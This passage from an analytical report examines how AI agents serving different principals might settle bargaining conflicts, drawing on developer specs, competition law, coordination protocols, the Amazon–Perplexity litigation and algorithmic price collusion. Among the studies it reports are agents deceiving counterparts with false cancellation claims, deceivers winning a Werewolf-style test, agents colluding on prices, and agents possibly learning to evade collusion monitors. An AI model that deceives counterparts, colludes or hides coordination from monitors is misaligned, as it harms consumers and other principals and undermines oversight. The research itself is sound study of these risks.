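OpenAI has a principled reason to leave such matters to its customers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Deciding whether agents should seek the largest total gain or the most equal shares in millions of deals would be such a judgment. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but accepts that rules make sense where predictability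 is critical or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Bargaining between strangers' agents arguably meets both conditions.

A modest rule could respect both positions. For example, before talks begin, an agent could ask its principal which of several defensible outcomes to accept, and propose a fair coin toss if it has no answer. The 2025 Model Spec already requires autonomous work to have an agreed scope that covers costs, trade-offs and when to stop for approval. That scope could easily include bargaining limits. However, neither company's document can guarantee the behaviour it describes, and both developers acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

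### Competition law

Developers who wanted to agree on a norm would also have to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Torges notes that both mergers and industry self-regulation fall under it, but leaves open how far it would limit the coordination he proposes. Several kinds of agreement look vulnerable:

- **A common rule for dividing gains.** If every developer's agents split the difference between buyer and seller, the developers would be influencing prices in markets where they don't even trade. A customer could also complain that they had agreed not to compete by offering a tougher negotiator.
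- **A rule that maximises the parties' total payoff.** Between a buyer and a seller, this can be harmless. Between two rival sellers, it can recommend a cartel, as in the earlier example of two firms that restrict their output.
- **A refusal to deal with agents that follow other norms.** This could shut a new developer out of the market.
- **A joint system.** Regulators could treat it as a merger, and it might handle confidential information from companies that compete with each other.

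These challenges are possible, and their outcome would depend on the agreement's terms and effects. An agreement that exempts rival sellers from a total-maximising rule would be easier to defend than one that applies the rule to every deal. Regulators could help developers by stating in advance which kinds of agreement are safe.

Developers may be able to coordinate without making an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both let anyone reuse their documents without permission. If one of them published a rule for choosing between defensible outcomes, others could copy it without discussion, as the follower does in Torges's toy model. This would be harder to challenge legally than a private deal. A developer that also urged its rivals to adopt its rule would take a greater legal risk than one that only published it.

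## Platform rules, protocols, standards and law

Groups other than developers could also settle a norm in advance. A marketplace can set terms for every agent that trades there, engineers can build a procedure into the messages that agents exchange, and courts and legislatures can decide what an agent may do without permission. So far, most of this work helps agents connect, identify themselves and keep records. Little of it would settle whether the agents in the running example should choose plan B, plan S or a coin toss.

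### Who governs the meeting

The possible responses to a clash between agents depend on who has authority over them. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Typical failures | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Misread handoffs, errors that spread from agent to agent | That organisation |
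| Several organisations share a rulebook | Bad-faith bargaining, exhausted shared resources, collusion, unauthorised deals | Each organisation for its own agents; the participants jointly, or the platform, for the rest |
| No common authority | Fake identities, manipulated reputations, norms that nobody chose | Each organisation for its own agents; only voluntary joint projects for the rest |

The failures accumulate, so agents with no common authority also face everything in the rows above.

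A single organisation can end a dispute between its own agents by telling them what to do, as the release manager's order of priority did in the software-testing experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. Two independent companies can't settle a dispute this way because neither can instruct the other's agents. An organisation may also be wrong about which of these settings it is in. If a customer sends an agent to a service built for humans, the service has to deal with an agent that somebody else governs.

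### Several organisations under one rulebook

The participants can write a shared rulebook themselves, or a platform can impose one as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because an international body sets the framework. The participants may share a goal, like the 13 banks that tested joint fraud detection in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, or they may compete, like retailers whose software changes prices many times a day on one marketplace.

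Misunderstandings are the easiest problem to fix with a rulebook. Two agents can use the same message format and still mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". Reid and colleagues recommend that the rulebook define such terms, and that both agents confirm the terms of a deal in a structured message before the deal becomes binding. In the running example, this would help if both agents agreed on plan B but had different versions of it in mind, though not if they understood each other and wanted different plans.

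Joint testing could reveal that kind of clash before deployment. No company can test the whole system alone because it can't inspect the other companies' agents, so a rulebook can require everyone to enter their agents in a shared test environment and share the results. Where no such environment exists, Reid and colleagues suggest that a company simulate plausible counterparts, possibly with copies of its own agent, though they consider this less valid. The LOLA agents coordinated far better with their training partners than with agents from other training runs, which shows how misleading such a test can be. Even after a good test reveals a clash, the companies would still have to decide whose agent should change.

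Rulebooks can also set out how to handle disputes after a deal. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of talks that last several days, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. The company can't cancel the purchase on its own. A second check before closing would have prevented the overspending, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel. For harder cases, the rulebook can name arbitrators and specify what evidence they will accept. Each organisation would sign its part of a shared record that nobody can alter without being detected. A signature commits the organisation to its account of events but doesn't prove the account is true.

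These provisions assume that the agents made a deal, but when the agents mismatch in the running example, there is no deal to dispute. The rulebook would need a clause for deadlocks, which would select an outcome. If the clause says that a fair coin decides when the agents can't agree, each company can be sure of its average payoff from the coin, which is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. No available outcome is better for both, and neither company has a reason to accept less than its average, so the coin decides the outcome whether or not the agents negotiate.

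If the two companies write the rulebook themselves, they will disagree about this clause for the same reasons they disagree about the plans. A platform can avoid that argument by offering take-it-or-leave-it terms. Both companies would accept the coin if the alternative was for their agents to randomise privately, with expected payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3. But the platform could also use this power to impose a rule that favours itself.

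#### Dividing a shared resource

Fairness is an explicit issue in rules for shared resources. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents draw on a renewable resource such as a fishery or pasture. Given neutral instructions, most groups quickly exhausted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. Voluntary restraint is a weak remedy because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't.

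The platform can enforce a limit through prices, quotas or rationing. All of these can protect the resource, but they divide it differently. Prices allocate it to whoever can pay most, equal quotas give everyone the same amount, and rationing by need requires someone to judge need. A platform that picks one of them for technical convenience is therefore also choosing a norm for who gets the resource.

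#### Reputation and binding promises

A platform can also record agents' behavior and show the record to future counterparts. This discourages an agent from lying, or from building up trust over many small deals and then cheating on a large one. It does less to discourage stubbornness, because a public record of the first company always holding out for B might persuade later counterparts to accept B.

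Binding promises can also help or harm coordination. Reid and colleagues recommend smart contracts and similar devices that let agents make enforceable commitments. Two agents could use one to promise to follow a coin toss. But the first company's agent could use one to bind itself to B before the talks began, which is how a commitment race starts. A platform could reduce this danger by enforcing only promises that both sides have signed.

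Some tools let an agent prove a claim without revealing everything behind it. For example, an agent could show that its company can afford a purchase without disclosing the company's balance. This would work for facts that a bank or registry can certify. A company's valuation of plan B is harder to certify because it may depend on forecasts that only the company has made.

### Meetings with no common authority

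On the open internet, an agent may not know whom its counterpart represents, or even whether the counterpart is an AI system. Reid and colleagues describe two ways an organisation can operate under these conditions. It can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, such as answering product questions or checking claims forms, so that little can go wrong, or it can deploy a more capable agent and join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and conduct.

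In this setting, an agent has trouble telling a good-faith conflict from an attack. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, some agents must deceive the others. The deceivers won 70% of games, although the game would be roughly balanced among competent human players. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assume that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

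That advice appears to conflict with the norm-adaptive agents of Stastny and colleagues, which check whether a departure fits another acceptable norm before they punish it. An agent can follow the advice and still adapt if its list of acceptable norms is short and fixed before the talks, so that the counterpart can't add to it. Even if the agent doesn't trust the counterpart, it can then lose at most the difference between its preferred norm and another norm on the list.

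Reputation is much less reliable when anyone can create new identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. One principal could use many agents to praise each other, or abandon an agent with a bad record and start again. Technical standards for verifiable digital identities are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites, as the closest model.

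Norms can also form without anyone choosing them. Reid and colleagues cite work by Ashery and co-workers in which populations of language models spontaneously settled on universal conventions and developed strong collective biases. Such conventions help in pure coordination problems, but in a bargaining problem they can lock in an early advantage. If most early agents in the first company's position held out for B, agents in the second company's position would learn to accept it, and newcomers would find B already established. Reid and colleagues warn that colluding agents might shape such conventions deliberately, but stress that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale.

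### What MCP and A2A settle

Many AI agents already use shared protocols, which are agreed formats and procedures for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, standardises how an agent finds and uses outside tools such as databases and file systems. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent hands a task to another and receives the result.

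Qian, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *MPAC* that MCP and A2A both assume one principal who owns and trusts all the agents. In their example, two engineers' coding agents edit the same files, one to repair a security bug and the other to reorganise the login code. MCP gives both agents access to the files but has no procedure for resolving the conflict. A2A lets an agent in charge assign the work, but neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Letting two lead agents talk to each other only moves the conflict up a level, because nobody is in charge of them both.

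If two companies were choosing between B and S, their agents could use MCP to look up costs and forecasts, and A2A to exchange offers. The agents would still need a norm to choose between them.

### The Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol

Qian and colleagues designed MPAC, the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, to work alongside MCP and A2A when agents have different principals. It has layers for sessions, intentions, operations, conflicts and governance. A program called the coordinator keeps the official order of events. In the version they recommend for separate organisations, a meeting runs as follows.

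1. Each agent joins the session and identifies itself. The coordinator assigns it a role under the session's rules, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter.
2. Each agent announces what it plans to do, which resources the plan affects and how long the announcement stands.
3. The coordinator compares the announcements. If they overlap or contradict each other, it sends a conflict report to the agents involved.
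4. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can give reasons. If they can't settle the conflict, an agent can refer it to an arbiter.
5. Someone with the necessary authority issues a binding decision. If none arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and rejects further changes to them.
6. An agent proposes its change, waits for the coordinator's approval, carries it out and reports it. The report includes digital fingerprints of the files before and after, and the coordinator rejects a change based on an outdated version.

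In the running example, one agent would announce B and the other S. The coordinator would report the conflict before either company had spent anything. If both agents disputed the report, an arbiter would choose a plan. MPAC specifies who may make that choice but not how. A utilitarian arbiter would choose B and an egalitarian one would choose S, so the companies could end up disagreeing about the arbiter instead. If they couldn't agree on one, the freeze would leave them with no project and payoffs of 0, the same as a mismatch.

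#### Test results

The researchers implemented MPAC separately in two programming languages. The two versions passed 223 tests between them, including 66 that checked whether the rules could be bypassed, for example by impersonating an arbiter. They also exchanged 14 messages in both directions with no differences in format. These tests show that the software follows its specification.

Qian and colleagues then ran seven demonstrations, and Claude agents made the decisions in most of them. In the coding example, the coordinator detected the overlap, and both agents independently concluded that the security repair should go first. They already shared a norm about urgent repairs, perhaps because they ran on the same model.

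In another demonstration, which was closer to a bargaining problem, three agents planned a family's five-day trip. The father's agent wanted to camp on days 2 and 3, and the mother's wanted a boutique hotel on day 2. They settled on the hotel for day 2 and camping for day 3, a form of taking turns. In a third demonstration, two agents refused to give way, and a third Claude agent that had been told to act as a judge decided for them. None of these demonstrations tests whether agents built on different standards of fairness would accept a common arbiter.

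The researchers also timed three agents reviewing a change to a software project. In the baseline, the agents worked one after another with human mediation.

| | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.8 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Time the agents spent deciding | 63.1 seconds | 57.1 seconds |
| Time spent waiting or redoing work | 68.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

With MPAC, the agents worked at the same time, so the total is shorter than the sum of the other two rows. The table comes from a single run of each method, and Qian and colleagues present it as a demonstration that the savings can be large. The MPAC run both introduced the protocol and had the agents work simultaneously. A third run, with simultaneous work but without MPAC, would have shown how much of the saving came from the protocol.

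MPAC assumes that the coordinator is honest, and the current software runs only one. This is a weakness for companies that distrust each other, because a company that ran the coordinator could in principle alter the order of events or delay the other's messages. Both companies would need to trust whoever operated it.

### A "social harness" for agents

Even cooperative agents can lose track of their own conversations. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* by having agents schedule meetings for a professor, students and teaching assistants. A run succeeded only if all the agents agreed on a time and kept their earlier appointments. The table covers a group meeting between a professor and five teaching assistants, with ten runs per setting. In the mixed teams, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4.

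| How the agents communicated | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Success, mixed team | Messages, all GPT-5.4 | Messages, mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs, with a separate memory for each conversation | 30% | 0% | 242 | 126 |
| In pairs, with one memory for all conversations | 50% | 90% | 237 | 204 |
| In a group channel | 60% | 80% | 10 | 46 |

With separate memories, the professor's agent could not combine what different assistants had told it. Some mixed teams talked endlessly, and others put different times in different calendars. Shared memory largely fixed these problems for the mixed teams. The group channel sharply reduced the number of messages, but agents often talked over each other because they began replying before seeing the latest message. Each setting had only ten runs, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run.

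These agents mostly had the same goal, so their failures were failures of communication. A different task in the study shows how an allocation rule can emerge by default. Several students each wanted a private meeting with a professor, whose agent had not been told to favor early requests over serving more students. The agent typically gave out slots in order of request and turned later students away, even when moving an earlier meeting would have made room for everyone.

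When Chugh and colleagues replaced one assistant's agent with one that replied promptly but kept making excuses, success in the group channel with five assistants fell from 60% to 10% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 50% for the mixed teams. The other agents had no rule about how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. An agent could also deceive another by falsely claiming that the other's existing appointment had been cancelled. This worked in every run between two GPT-5.4 agents and in 20–30% of runs with a mixed pair. The researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, which may explain part of that gap.

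#### The five layers

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other principals' agents. It has five layers.

- **Identity.** Each agent signs its messages, so that recipients can verify who sent them and for which principal.
- **Ordered communication.** Group messages arrive reliably and in the same order, and agents take turns to speak when a mistake would be hard to reverse.
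- **Personal firewalls.** Each agent screens incoming messages for threats, false authority and breaches of agreed procedure.
- **Shared norms.** For valuable tasks, agents adopt a formal contract that says who may speak, about what, and when the conversation ends.
- **Institutions.** Monitors can examine signed records after the event, and can withdraw access from agents that misbehave.

The layer for shared norms comes closest to determining an outcome. For example, a rule that four out of five assistants are enough for a meeting determines whether the group meets on Tuesday without one of them or postpones for everyone. A contract for the running example could likewise include the fair coin. But somebody would have to write that clause, and Chugh and colleagues leave who defines the policies to future work. They recognise that agreement alone is not enough, because the principals care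 which outcome their agents agree on. Their experiments don't test the proposed layers, so the case for the design rests on the failures it is meant to prevent.

The table compares the proposals on the point that matters for a bargaining problem.

| Proposal | What it settles | If the agents want different plans |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent uses a tool | It has no procedure |
| A2A | How one agent gives another a task | The agent in charge decides, if there is one |
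| MPAC | How agents report conflicts, and who may resolve them | An arbiter decides by an unspecified standard, or work stops |
| Social harness | Who is speaking, in what order and under which contract | The contract decides, if its authors included a rule |

### Amazon and the shopping agents

A dispute between Amazon and two AI companies concerns shopping agents, which arrived before anyone had agreed on norms for them. Amazon maintains that an app that shops for customers should operate openly and respect each shop's decision whether to take part. It compares such apps to food delivery services, which depend on restaurants' cooperation. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant, compares the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. These comparisons to existing practices lead to opposite conclusions about whether a shop can turn an agent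 away.

Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity over Perplexity's AI shopping assistant began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to AI agents.

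The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the customer's own machine and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The judges did not decide which side's comparison was better.

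McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court disclaimed any general legal regime for AI agents and limited its holding to the facts before it. The outcome might differ for an agent that opened Amazon's pages from its developer's own servers. The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract law therefore lets Amazon set the norm itself, at least for customers who have accepted its terms.

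Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In its August opinion, the court had warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent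 with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's assistant works differently from the court's description, it may be able to argue that the August ruling doesn't apply.

#### Why identification alone doesn't settle it

A rule requiring agents to identify themselves affects which agents get access, even if it looks neutral and technical. If a shop uses identification to block agents, those that comply lose access, while those that hide may keep it. Developers have a reason to comply only if identified agents are let in. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service of this kind in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

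Amazon and the developers have a bargaining problem only if some arrangement would benefit both, such as access for agents that identify themselves and follow agreed limits. The dispute would then be about which arrangement to choose. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop, so it may prefer having no outside agents to any terms the developers could accept. In that case, no arrangement would benefit both, and better norms for choosing among such arrangements wouldn't help.

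Amazon's argument also rests on its ownership of the shop, which impartial welfare functions leave out. Perplexity can reply that the customer owns the account and the computer. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, sees problems with both positions. If every site could set enforceable conditions, people might break rules they had never read. Site owners also tend to claim more control than they need, but they do need some power to keep out hostile traffic. Amazon could still bring legal claims against customers for using an assistant that its terms forbid.

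### Official standards

Official work on AI agents has so far concentrated on making them secure, identifiable and compatible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. This work matters whenever strangers' agents meet, but two agents could prove who they represent, exchange messages securely and still disagree about plans B and S.

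Reid and colleagues come closer to the problem in their report for the Australian government, recognising that agents may share an interest in completing a task but disagree over how to divide the value it creates. Their remedies include standards of conduct, arbitration, reputation systems and enforceable promises, but they don't specify how agents should divide that value. They also make no policy recommendations, because the report's purpose is to show governments where neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can act.

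One such gap is identity on the open internet, which Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body could address with government funding. There is also no emergency stop. If a fault spreads across several marketplaces or tool directories, no single operator can halt it, and an operator that tried might be liable for the interruption. They also warn that large suppliers could adopt incompatible standards, making it harder for their customers' agents to work together.

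A standards body could make some progress on outcome selection without deciding what is fair. It could define a common format in which agents list the rules they accept, and a source of random numbers that both sides can verify. Hardly anyone has a reason to prefer one format or one fair random source to another, so agreeing on them is close to a pure coordination problem. Two agents that both accept the utilitarian and inequity-averse rules could then discover this before they start and choose between the rules at random. It would be more contentious for the standard to specify what happens when the lists have no rule in common, because the body would then be choosing how to divide other people's gains. It could leave that case unspecified and still help agents that accept more than one rule.

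### When a common norm harms others

Every measure so far aims to help agents agree, but agreement can harm people who are not party to it. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose 28% in markets with two stations, while Reid and colleagues, citing a study by Assad and co-workers, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. The stations' programs had no explicit channel for communicating and were much simpler than today's language-model agents. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents have also converged on high prices in simulations.

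After enough price changes, pricing agents can learn from each other's responses to keep prices high, even though nobody told them to. When one agent cuts its price, its rival does the same, and both earn less. When it raises its price, the rival often follows.

The earlier example of two firms shows why fast software makes this easier. Each firm earns 16 per round by competing and 18 if both restrict their output. A firm that breaks ranks while the other holds back can earn 20.25 for one round, by producing 4.5 instead of 3. If the other firm then competes in every later round, the cheater gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in each round afterwards. Holding back is the better choice whenever

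2δ/(1 − δ) > 2.25, or δ > 0.53,

where δ is again the discount factor. If the firms set prices once a year, a firm in financial trouble might not be that patient. If software resets them every hour, δ is almost 1, and cheating pays only until the rival's next price change.

A shared test environment that scored only the participants' payoffs would rate such agents highly, so it should also measure what buyers pay. In the example, the firms gain 4 in total from restricting output, while the buyers lose 14.

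Firms that profit when their agents coordinate on prices have little reason to look for it, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared rulebook require monitoring. Participants would check their agents' messages and written reasoning for signs of coordination. The platform would watch for prices that move together and could suspend the agents involved. Reid and colleagues warn developers not to train agents against these checks, because the agents might learn to coordinate in ways that are harder to detect. Price patterns are ambiguous evidence, since competitors that are not coordinating also raise prices at the same time when their costs rise. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, which is a reason to give an outside regulator access to the records.

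Several tools that help agents cooperate could also help a cartel. Lasting identities make it easier to recognise and punish a seller that undercuts the others. Enforceable promises can bind sellers to an agreed price, and agents that can read each other's code can check that nobody plans to cheat. A platform can limit this by allowing such tools between a buyer and a seller but not between rival sellers. Under that rule, the two companies in the running example could still coordinate on a joint project, unless they also compete with each other and the project gives them a way to raise prices.
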